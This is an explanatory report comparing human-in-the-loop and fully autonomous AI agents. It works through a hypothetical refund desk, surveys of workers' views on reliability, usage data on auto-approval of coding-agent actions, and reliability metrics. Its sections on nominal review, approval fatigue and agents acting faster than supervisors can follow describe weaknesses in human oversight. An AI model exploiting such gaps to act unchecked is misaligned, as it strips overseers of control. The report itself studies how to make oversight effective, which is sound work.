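# Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous AI at work: what people mean by reliability and what follows for oversight

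## Ways of dividing work between AI and people

With human-in-the-loop AI, a person must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. With fully autonomous AI, the output takes effect without a person seeing the individual case first or watching it happen. In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, 17% described reliable AI as AI that runs on its own and 70% as AI plus human review. However, "human review" can mean anything from a clerk reading every letter before it goes out to an auditor checking a few files a month later.

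The choice matters more with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps, such as sending messages, editing records or running code. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, whereas an agent may have already transferred money by the time anyone notices a mistake. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of the term, and the leading companies emphasize different features. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own process and use of tools. The word "independently" is unhelpful because it makes freedom from supervision part of the definition of an agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent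 to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### One refund desk, seven arrangements

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. For each request, an AI agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the shop's refund rules and decides whether to pay the refund. It can also send the money, update the order record and write to the customer. In what follows, only the oversight policy changes. This policy sets which cases a person sees, when they see them and what power they have to change them.

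When an agent needs approval before each action, it stops at every consequential step and waits for a clerk to say yes or no. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this action gating. One request can involve three such steps (the payment, the change to the record and the letter), so a strict version of the policy sends the clerk up to 3,000 prompts a week.

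Reviewing finished output cuts the prompts to 1,000. The agent works through each case but holds the payment, the record change and the letter for the clerk to review together. This is still human-in-the-loop because the clerk reviews them before they take effect, but the clerk may see none of the steps that led to them. If the agent opened the wrong customer's order early on, the letter can still read well. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues warn that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

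With selective review, the clerk gets only the cases most likely to be wrong or most costly if wrong. The shop might pick out refunds above $200 and requests where the customer's story conflicts with the delivery record, say 100 a week. Those 100 are human-in-the-loop and the other 900 are fully autonomous. Together they form a hybrid review workflow, a process that combines AI output with human checking of some or all cases. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives a public-sector example: a benefits system that detects income records that conflict with the declared income, alerts an official and hands over the case. The EDPS also warns against assuming that such handovers are automatic. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built it a way to defer.

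In live monitoring, or human-on-the-loop, the agent pays refunds as it goes while a supervisor watches the running list and can stop a single payment or the whole agent. A refund is paid unless the supervisor intervenes, whereas under the earlier policies it is held until the clerk acts.

A later audit takes place after the money has been paid out. On Friday a clerk picks 50 of the week's 1,000 closed cases at random and reworks them. The clerk can reopen a case, write to a customer or get the rules changed for the following week, but cannot stop the original payment. A desk whose only check is this audit is therefore running fully autonomous AI, however careful the auditor is.

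The shop could also replace the clerk with a second AI that reads each proposed refund and passes or blocks it. Feng and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since an agent's "user" in their scheme may be a person or another AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks more narrowly, as a supplement to human review for properties that need no judgement, such as whether a refund exceeds the price the customer paid. The desk is fully autonomous if the second model's decision is final, because no person has seen the case, but it uses selective review if that model sends doubtful cases to a clerk.

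In the last arrangement, nobody checks the agent's work. The agent decides 1,000 requests and makes the payments, and the shop hears about a mistake only if a customer complains. Customers who were wrongly refused have far more reason to complain than those who were wrongly paid.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The phrase "in the loop" is much older than AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person in the loop has a different job in each.

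In aviation, the loop is a control loop, in which a person or device corrects the aircraft's drift and each correction changes the drift. In *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, the "Man in the Loop" volume of a NASA series, Smith (1967) modelled the pilot mathematically as a component of the circuit, with a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot. Once autopilots kept them steady, the pilot's main role changed from stabilising the aircraft to managing it. Smith already recognised that a pilot who may have to break into an automatic loop must be actively monitoring it beforehand, and that a human operator can need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to how a system responds, which may be too long in an emergency.

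In the debate over weapons, the person's role is to give permission. Most later usage echoes three definitions in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, however, that the US directive on such weapons counts the supervised kind as "autonomous" too, although it has a separate name for it. An AI agent that issues refunds while a supervisor watches would be autonomous in the directive's sense but not fully autonomous in the sense this report uses for office work.

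In machine learning, the "human in the loop" may be someone who never sees a live case. People select and label the examples a model learns from, and they score its answers so that further training can improve it. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, describes this work alongside three everyday uses of the phrase: AI that assists a person, AI that hands over to a person at key moments (as OpenAI's Operator agent did for passwords and payment details), and people who check the final product. A software vendor could therefore call a refund agent human-in-the-loop because people graded its answers during training, even if nobody at the shop using it checks the refunds.

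Engineers meanwhile tried to grade the division of labour. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, which were taking over dangerous work from divers, and devised a ten-level scale of automation. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. At the levels between, the computer suggests, acts once a person agrees, or acts unless a person objects. The scale proved influential, but it gives each machine a single number, even if the machine automates some parts of a job more than others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) and let each have its own level. At the refund desk, the agent might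 fetch the order and weigh the claim without help, only recommend a decision, and leave the payment to a clerk. Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed judging a design first by how it affects the performance of the people involved, then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its consequences are.

Feng and colleagues turned the question round and graded agents by the role left to the user. Applied to refunds, their five levels look like this:

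- As an *operator*, the clerk runs each case and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft.
- As a *collaborator*, the clerk shares the caseload with the agent, edits its work and can take over at any point.
- As a *consultant*, the clerk gives advice and preferences when the agent asks, and requests changes without making them directly.
- As an *approver*, the clerk hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action on a list that needs consent.
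- As an *observer*, the clerk can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the scheme for corporate risk management. It applies the five levels to agents that companies build for their own use, with stricter governance at higher levels. The scheme's labels need careful reading. An "approver" approves only some actions. A shop that requires consent for every payment fits this level, since payments can be on the list of actions that need approval. Requiring consent for every step would give the agent less autonomy than the level allows. The "observer" level, which Feng and colleagues call fully autonomous, includes a person with an off-switch. If that person is watching live, the arrangement is human-on-the-loop.

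### When, how many, what they know, what they can change

A ladder puts every arrangement above or below every other. The seven refund desks resist that, because they differ in several respects at once.

| Arrangement | When a person sees a case | Cases seen per week | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Before each step takes effect | 1,000 | Allow or refuse the step |
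| Review of finished output | Before the result takes effect | 1,000 | Correct, approve or reject the result |
| Selective review | Before the result takes effect | 100 | Correct, approve or reject the result |
| Live monitoring | As it happens | Up to 1,000 | Stop a payment or the agent |
| Later audit | After it has taken effect | 50 | Reopen the case, revise the rules |
| Second AI, verdict final | Never | 0 | Nothing |
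| No checking | Never | 0 | Nothing |

The EDPS regards oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. But seeing a case early helps little if the reviewer can't understand it. One clerk may see only "Refund $80: approve?" while another, at the same point in the workflow, sees the customer's message, the order history, the rule the agent applied and the agent's confidence score. Only the second clerk has enough information to disagree, which is why the EDPS asks for confidence scores and a clear rationale.

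A person's power over an AI system can vary independently of their knowledge of it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Someone can also have power formally but not in practice, such as a clerk who is allowed to overrule an AI agent but expects trouble if the agent turns out to have been right.

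A clerk who sees all 1,000 cases as one-line prompts is more "in the loop" by timing and share of cases than an auditor who reads 50 complete files and can rewrite the refund rules, but the auditor is well ahead in knowledge and power.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A manager who approves 200 refunds in a minute spends 0.3 seconds on each. The process is still formally human-in-the-loop, because no money moves until the manager clicks. The operator of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has more time, about half a second to override the gun. Smith's reaction delay would take up at least a third of the refund manager's time. Human Rights Watch noted that commentators doubt whether supervision like that of the C-RAM is effective, though it classes the gun as automatic rather than fully autonomous. It does count a weapon as fully autonomous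 if a person is nominally on the loop but supervises so little that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. The EDPS considers a decision process equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, which some writers call "quasi-automation". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result.

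Review that exists only on paper is usually called nominal, and review that catches and corrects errors is called effective. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many routine requests, can make review nominal. Fast approval is good evidence that a review is nominal, but not proof, because the test is whether an error had a real chance of being stopped. For example, a manager who approves 200 refunds in a minute may be applying one considered decision to all of them, if they are for the same cancelled concert and the manager has already confirmed the cancellation and had the list matched against ticket sales.

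The second awkward case is an agent that runs for hours and submits one result. The shop tells it on Friday evening to clear a backlog of 1,000 requests, and on Monday a manager receives a spreadsheet of proposed payments to sign. For the payments, this is review of finished output. But if the agent also asked 300 customers for photographs over the weekend and closed the requests of those who didn't reply, those steps took effect without review. The label "review of finished output" is accurate for the payments but not for these earlier steps, so the policy has to apply to actions and their effects rather than to the job as a whole.

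Even when everything does wait for the manager's signature, the manager may be unable to check it. Research agents, which run experiments and write up the results, show this problem more clearly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A finished manuscript may report only the best of many attempts, and a reader cannot tell this from the manuscript alone. The manager has the same problem with the Monday spreadsheet, unless it comes with the agent's log and the manager has time to read some of it.

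Live monitoring has a problem similar to the 200 clicks, because an agent can act faster than a supervisor can read. If an agent spreads 1,000 refunds over a 40-hour week, it pays 25 an hour, which an attentive supervisor can follow. If it saves them up and pays them all in ten minutes, the rate is 100 a minute. The supervisor can still stop the agent, but most of the payments will have gone out before anyone has read the first few lines.

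## What workers mean by reliable AI, and how much autonomy they grant

The 17% and the 70% come from a survey by Connext Global (2026), a company that supplies other businesses with remote staff. The company recruited respondents through Pollfish, an online survey platform, and excluded anyone who did not use AI in their daily work. The 70% combines the 35% who chose AI plus light review with the 35% who chose AI plus dedicated oversight. The company also asked respondents how AI performs for them day to day.

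| Subject | Answers the company published |
|---|---|
| What reliable AI looks like | Runs on its own 17%; AI plus light review 35%; AI plus dedicated oversight 35% |
| How often AI needs attention | Almost every time 28%; sometimes 54%; can usually run without much attention 4% |
| How often AI is right without fixes | Most of the time 37%; sometimes 45%; rarely 16%; almost never 2% |
| Time to fix output, against doing the work by hand | About the same 46%; more 11% |
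| Follow-up work | Editing or fixing 42%; review or approval 34%; rarely any 4% |
| Where AI breaks down (several answers possible) | Left out details or context 42%; caused extra work 32%; sounded confident but was wrong 31%; made a customer situation worse 19% |
| Personal involvement in AI harming an outcome | Any 60%; including frustration or complaints 18%, lost revenue or customers 11% |
| Expected need for human review | Will rise significantly 26%; will rise somewhat 38% |

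The figures on fixing time apply only to output that needs fixing. A worker whose AI is right nine times in ten may spend longer fixing the tenth output than doing that task by hand, and still save a lot of time over the week.

The forecast of more review could also hold if AI improves. Suppose the refund desk's AI gets good enough that the clerk checks 5% of the requests it handles instead of 10%, while the number it handles grows from 1,000 a week to 4,000. The clerk would then review 200 requests a week instead of 100.

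### Testing the headline

Connext Global gains if companies conclude that AI needs people working alongside it, and its report ends by inviting readers to get in touch. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company wrote the questions and decided which answers to publish. The published answers add up to only 87% on reliability and 86% on attention. The other 13% on reliability may have been unsure, or may have picked an option that the report leaves out. Even if all of them had favoured AI that runs on its own, that side would reach only 30%, against 70% for review, so the ranking holds among the people who answered. It is harder to judge how well they represent AI users in general, because the company gives no margin of error and does not describe a random sample.

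In Connext Global's press release *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* (2026), the 17% are people who think AI can run on its own "with minimal human involvement", which is more than none. Respondents had to decide for themselves where minimal involvement ends and light review begins, and someone who glances at one refund in fifty could reasonably choose either answer. Another 35% chose light review, so the company could have used the same data for a headline saying that 52% of users think reliable AI needs a light review at most.

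The report's heading wrongly describes the 17% as a share of "U.S. adults", and HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers, repeated the error. The survey covered only people who use AI in their daily work, who are a minority even among employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a panel recruited by random sampling, reports that 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week.

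Some retellings also changed the subject. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* (2026) presented a description of reliable AI as a statement about trust, but the two can differ. A worker who thinks reliable AI would run on its own may trust no AI now on the market, while one who thinks reliable AI includes human review may happily send AI-written emails without reading them.

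In the survey, 37% of users find AI right without fixes "most of the time". This is a share of people, and it is easy to mistake for the share of AI output that is right. If ten workers used an AI that was right in exactly 60 cases out of 100, four might call that "most of the time" and six "sometimes". The survey result would then be 40% against 60%, although all ten had the same tool with the same record.

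*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a July 2026 survey that asked a probability sample of 1,106 employed US adults about ten work tasks individually. Across the tasks in which people used AI, they kept 66% of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% they didn't change at all, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. So nearly everyone edits, as Connext Global also found, but most of the editing is light. These figures come from workers' own reports about each task rather than a count of documents, and Epoch AI warns that editing is not a direct measure of quality. Workers may leave an output unedited because they missed its errors.

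Epoch's results on time are also less negative. Workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before. People may hand over whole tasks where AI already does them well, so these figures don't establish that handing over more of a task saves more time.

### Three reasons for ticking the same box

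Suppose three people at the refund desk all tick "AI plus light review". The clerk ticks it because the agent gets about 100 in every 1,000 refunds wrong, and someone has to catch the errors. The bookkeeper ticks it because they don't consider any figure reliable, whoever produced it, until someone else has checked it. The manager ticks it because a particular person has to answer for a refund that goes wrong.

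If the desk has an agent that gets 1 refund in 1,000 wrong, the clerk, once convinced of that figure, moves to "runs on its own", because finding one mistake doesn't justify spending a week reading 1,000 files.

The bookkeeper keeps the human check but may accept one that covers fewer cases. The shop knows the agent's error rate only because people checked its work, and the rate could change when the refund rules do. But a random audit of 50 cases a week would catch that single error only about one week in twenty.

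The manager's answer stays the same because it never depended on accuracy. The manager may not need the review either, because a person can be answerable for a week's refunds without having read them. Whether that is good enough depends on the law and on how the company is run.

If most of the 70% think like the clerk, they are judging the AI of January 2026, and the figure should shrink as models improve. If they think like the bookkeeper or the manager, much of it will remain even when models are far better. Connext Global published no reasons for the answers, so we can't tell how many respondents hold each view. It found that 63% see AI as right only "sometimes" or less often, which suggests that many think like the clerk, but a bookkeeper with a bad tool would have given the same answer.

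### What happens when people assume the AI is good

Some other surveys help here, because their designers asked respondents to suppose that the AI could do the job.

The largest study of workers' wishes, Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers came from Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so this was not a random sample, although its spread across sectors resembled that of the US workforce. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks, and 4 or more for only about 7%.

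Workers' reluctance to automate was partly unrelated to reliability. They wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed and for tasks where they feared losing the job, though both correlations were modest (−0.28 and −0.22). A fourth worker at the refund desk might therefore choose "AI plus review" to remain the reviewer.

A separate question asked how much collaboration between worker and AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which makes human involvement a matter of what the task requires. The five answers run from no collaboration to essential collaboration, and Shao and colleagues map them onto their Human Agency Scale. The middle answer, "moderate collaboration needed", was the most common in 47 of the 104 occupations. The researchers describe this level as an equal partnership in which person and AI outperform either alone, but workers who chose it said only that the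 task needed moderate collaboration.

Fifty-two AI experts also rated the same tasks. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought the technology required. Workers could know their jobs better than AI researchers do, or they could be underrating the AI. The study can't show which explanation is right, and its expert ratings describe the systems of early 2025.

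The paper's numbers have also been misreported. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the university's own news item, reports that 45.2% of respondents wanted an equal partnership. In the paper, 45.2% is the share of occupations, 47 out of 104. The news item also reports that 45% of people doubt AI's accuracy and reliability. In the paper, these are 45% of the 28% who voiced some concern about AI when describing how they would use it, or about 13% of participants. Workers who doubt AI's accuracy don't always reject it. One who wanted an AI research assistant gave the same reason as the clerk for checking its work: "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy."

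Simon Friis and James Riley found that the wider public supports automating far more occupations when AI performs better and costs less. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that they had 2,357 US adults rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Clerks behave the same way, but the rise can't be attributed to accuracy alone because cost changed too. In some occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people rejected AI however good it was. People who object to an AI therapist on principle want no AI in the role, rather than AI with a human reviewer.

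Most US adults would want both a human and AI to read medical scans, even if the AI were more accurate. In March 2026, interviewers for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,397 US adults and asked them to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at this task. In that case, 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone and 81% on both. One of the university's professors attributed this to a lack of trust in AI, although the question had asked respondents to assume the AI was more accurate. Even then, there is a good reason to want both, because a person may catch some of what the AI misses. Testing whether this is correct requires experiments that measure how people and AI perform together, which a poll can't do.

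Better AI changed many more minds in one survey than in the other, partly because people answered Quinnipiac as potential patients and Friis and Riley as observers of the labour market. The answer options also mattered. Quinnipiac offered "both" alongside the two extremes, while Friis and Riley had people judge automation and augmentation separately, so nobody could reject full automation simply by picking a compromise.

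People seem to prefer a mix of human and AI involvement when a survey offers it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave study, offered four options: AI only, an AI decision with human oversight, a human decision with AI assistance, and human only. The two mixed options together took 72% of answers in the first wave and 67% in the second, while "AI only" took 8% and then 7%. "Human only", for which Connext Global reported no equivalent, rose from 18% to 26%. Demand for leaving AI out grew even as AI tools improved, which suggests that respondents had not noticed the improvement.

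### The task and the stakes

Respondents had to imagine their own example for all of these questions except those about specific tasks. One Connext Global respondent may have been thinking of a meeting summary and another of a payroll run.

When researchers ask about specific tasks, the amount of autonomy people want AI to have varies widely. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people described in their own words how they wanted AI involved in nine kinds of task. They asked for it to carry out the task autonomously in 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of answers about translation. For other tasks, many wanted the AI to do the work but leave the judgement or the final commitment to them. One participant wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had done so, which would let them check the result afterwards instead of approving the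 action beforehand.

Answers are quite different when people are asked about AI decisions that would affect them personally. YouGov asked Americans what they would let AI do without any human review, and 55% said they definitely would not let it decide whether they got a job they had applied for. Only 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, the most accepted task on the list. Most workers who use AI are not affected by its decisions in this way, so they may disagree with the customers or job applicants who are about how much review is enough.

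People also hold AI to a stricter standard at work than at home. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked how important it was that AI tools give accurate results in each setting. Among 170 people who answered for both, 24.1% chose "extremely important" for work and 8.8% for private life. The shares choosing either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67.0% and 32.9%. Twenty-nine people gave the top rating only for work, and 3 gave it only for private life.

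The sample is small, though. Besanson and Todeschini recruited 300 people in four English-speaking countries through Prolific in September 2024, but lost 130 of them (43%) for this comparison. According to their appendix, about 14% of respondents were missing on each question, which could explain a loss of at most 28%, not 43%.

Besanson and Todeschini also left "accuracy" for respondents to define, and afterwards interpreted it as being correct enough for the purpose "without requiring frequent, costly human verification". By that standard, the 35% of Connext Global's respondents who chose dedicated oversight were describing AI that is not reliable. Both usages are reasonable. Besanson and Todeschini mean a property of the tool, while most of Connext Global's respondents seem to have meant the whole arrangement, including the reviewer.

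Besanson and Todeschini suggest that standards may be higher at work because people are accountable there. They cite experiments in which people checked a machine's advice more carefully when they were answerable for the result. If accountability is the reason, the manager's concern would be affecting how the clerk behaves. Besanson and Todeschini did not test this explanation against alternatives, such as the fact that mistakes at work often have worse consequences.

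### What people do once they have the tool

Workers may define reliable AI as reviewed AI without always reviewing it themselves. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, based on a survey run in December 2025, a month before the Connext fieldwork and on the same platform, reported that 40% of workers reviewed AI output every time and 25% most of the time. The other 35% reviewed it rarely or only occasionally, with 18% usually trusting the output as it was and 17% checking only when something seemed off. Resume Now sells software for writing résumés, and its numbers also need to be read with care. Only 40% of its 1,012 respondents had ever used AI tools for work, yet the answers on reviewing add up to 100%, and the company does not explain which respondents they cover.

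*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that studies of preferences mostly cover what workers want AI to do and leave open what happens once a system is in place. Usage records are better evidence of this than people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval.

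People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more because they approve fewer actions in advance. A user who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing the next one, and so has little need to interrupt. With auto-approval on, the agent doesn't ask for permission, so interrupting it is the main way to change course. Users who turn on auto-approval are moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop, in the terms introduced earlier.

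That switch probably explains only part of the increase. Suppose turns divide between the two modes as sessions do, and each mode has a fixed rate of interruption. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the rest. A gap that wide is hard to believe, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode. Anthropic offers two possible reasons for this. Experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, and they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

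Users sometimes interrupt the agent without having caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which fits the top complaint among Connext Global's respondents, missing context. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The agent also stops itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Users who know the agent will ask have one more reason to leave approvals off, although Anthropic concedes that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

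These records show when users intervened but not how closely they were watching, so it is hard to tell how much supervision remains. Users interrupt 9% of turns, and during the other 91% they may have followed every line or been away from the screen. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to sit and watch, but the very longest had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. Auto-approval removes the check on each action, but a programmer who lets the agent edit files freely may still read and test all of the code before releasing it.

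These habits look more like the bookkeeper's than the clerk's. A clerk who grew more confident would approve more automatically and interrupt less, but here the checking seems to have moved rather than gone away. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), which reports on a survey of 5,154 US adults in summer 2026, quotes the researcher Ognyanova: "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

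Selection effects also make the trend harder to interpret. Anthropic counted only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run on its own. And because manual approval is the default, some newcomers may have seemed cautious only because they hadn't yet found the setting to change it.

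The often-quoted figure of 73% comes from different data. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes, such as running a program or looking up a record, from the service other companies use to build products on its models. It found that 73% of them appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a looser standard than a person approving the output before it takes effect. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the figure as an upper bound. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't observe it. The 73% is a share of tool calls, not of companies or agents, so an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts hundreds of times.

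Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people stop doing it on long jobs first.

Anthropic also has an interest here, opposite to the staffing company's. It sells the agent, and it concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its users also differ from typical office workers. Anthropic (2026) later reported that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the February study, and software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works before anyone depends on it. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible,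 but Anthropic's example of one is emailing a customer, which the refund agent does up to 1,000 times a week.

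## Reliability as a property of the AI system

Most of the workers who described reliable AI in Connext Global's survey included a person checking it in their description. System reliability, by contrast, is how dependably the AI performs when nobody corrects it.

Engineers need more than a success rate to call a machine reliable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call an AI system reliable only if it can be depended on to do its job for a set length of time and within a specified range of conditions, with clear evidence to support the claim. For the refund agent, the shop first has to define failure, which includes paying the wrong amount and paying the right amount after skipping the identity check. It also has to specify which requests the claim covers, such as refunds under $500 under the current rules. Its evidence comes from tests and live cases,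 and is no longer valid when conditions change. Pan and colleagues would have the shop retest whatever a new prompt, model or refund rule affects.

Average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, leaves most of this out. If an agent gets 95% of test refunds right, the shop still doesn't know whether the same request would get the same answer tomorrow, or whether rewording it would change the answer. It also doesn't know which requests the agent is likely to get wrong, or whether a typical mistake costs $5 or $5,000. A test that scores only final answers would also mark an agent wrong for handing a case to a person when it lacks the information to decide, though Pan and colleagues count that as a success.

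### Consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

A consistent agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. Two customers with the same request could then get different answers, which might damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

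Outcome consistency is measured by running each task several times and recording p, the share of runs that succeed. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. This formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time.

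Two hypothetical agents both have 80% accuracy on 100 tasks. The steady agent always passes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20, so it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. The erratic agent passes each task 80% of the time, so it scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, on every task. The table shows what happens if each agent attempts every task five times and the erratic agent's runs are independent.

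| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks passed at least once in five runs | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Yes-or-no decisions right by majority vote | 80% | 94% |

The steady agent is easier to manage, because the shop can find out which kinds of request it gets wrong and send those to a clerk. But the erratic agent is easier to improve, because taking the majority answer of five runs raises its accuracy to 94%, while the steady agent would repeat its mistakes in every run. Voting uses five times as much computing, and it works only if the agent can decide five times before it acts.

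Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times. An agent can pass five times in a row by luck, so this makes erratic agents look steadier than they are. The erratic agent here would score about 0.49 on average in such a test, instead of 0.36.

They also measure whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of computing. An agent that reaches the right refund by a different route each time is harder to audit, and one that makes 3 tool calls on Monday and 47 on Tuesday for the same request is hard to budget for. But a high consistency score isn't always good, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use.

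### Robustness

A robust agent keeps performing well when conditions vary. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1. If the refund agent gets 80% of cases right normally and 60% when customers word the same requests differently, its robustness score is 0.75.

Robustness tests vary the wording of the request, the format of the agent's tools and data, and whether the tools work. A customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A database update might reorder the fields or change the date format. If a search times out, a robust agent tries again or reports that the source was unavailable, while a brittle one might treat the error as "no results found". At a refund desk, a two-minute database outage could then lead the agent to send customers letters saying that their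 orders don't exist.

### Predictability

An agent is predictable if its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail, which depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent is right in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores separate its successes from its failures. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

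Selective review depends most on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the refund agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and the clerk has time to look at 100. If the agent reports 90% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 90% of the time. But the clerk has no way to choose which cases to review, and a random 100 will contain only about 10 of the errors. If every wrong answer gets a lower score than every right one, the 100 lowest-scoring cases are exactly the 100 errors.

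Sending the clerk the lowest-scoring cases works even when the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the agent states 99% confidence when it is right and 97% when it is wrong. The clerk can still take the 100 lowest scores and see every error. But a rule that sends the clerk every case below 90% would send none. Calibration makes such thresholds meaningful and lets the shop estimate how many errors it is missing. If a well-calibrated agent is 99% confident in each of the 900 cases the clerk doesn't see, the shop can expect about nine errors among them.

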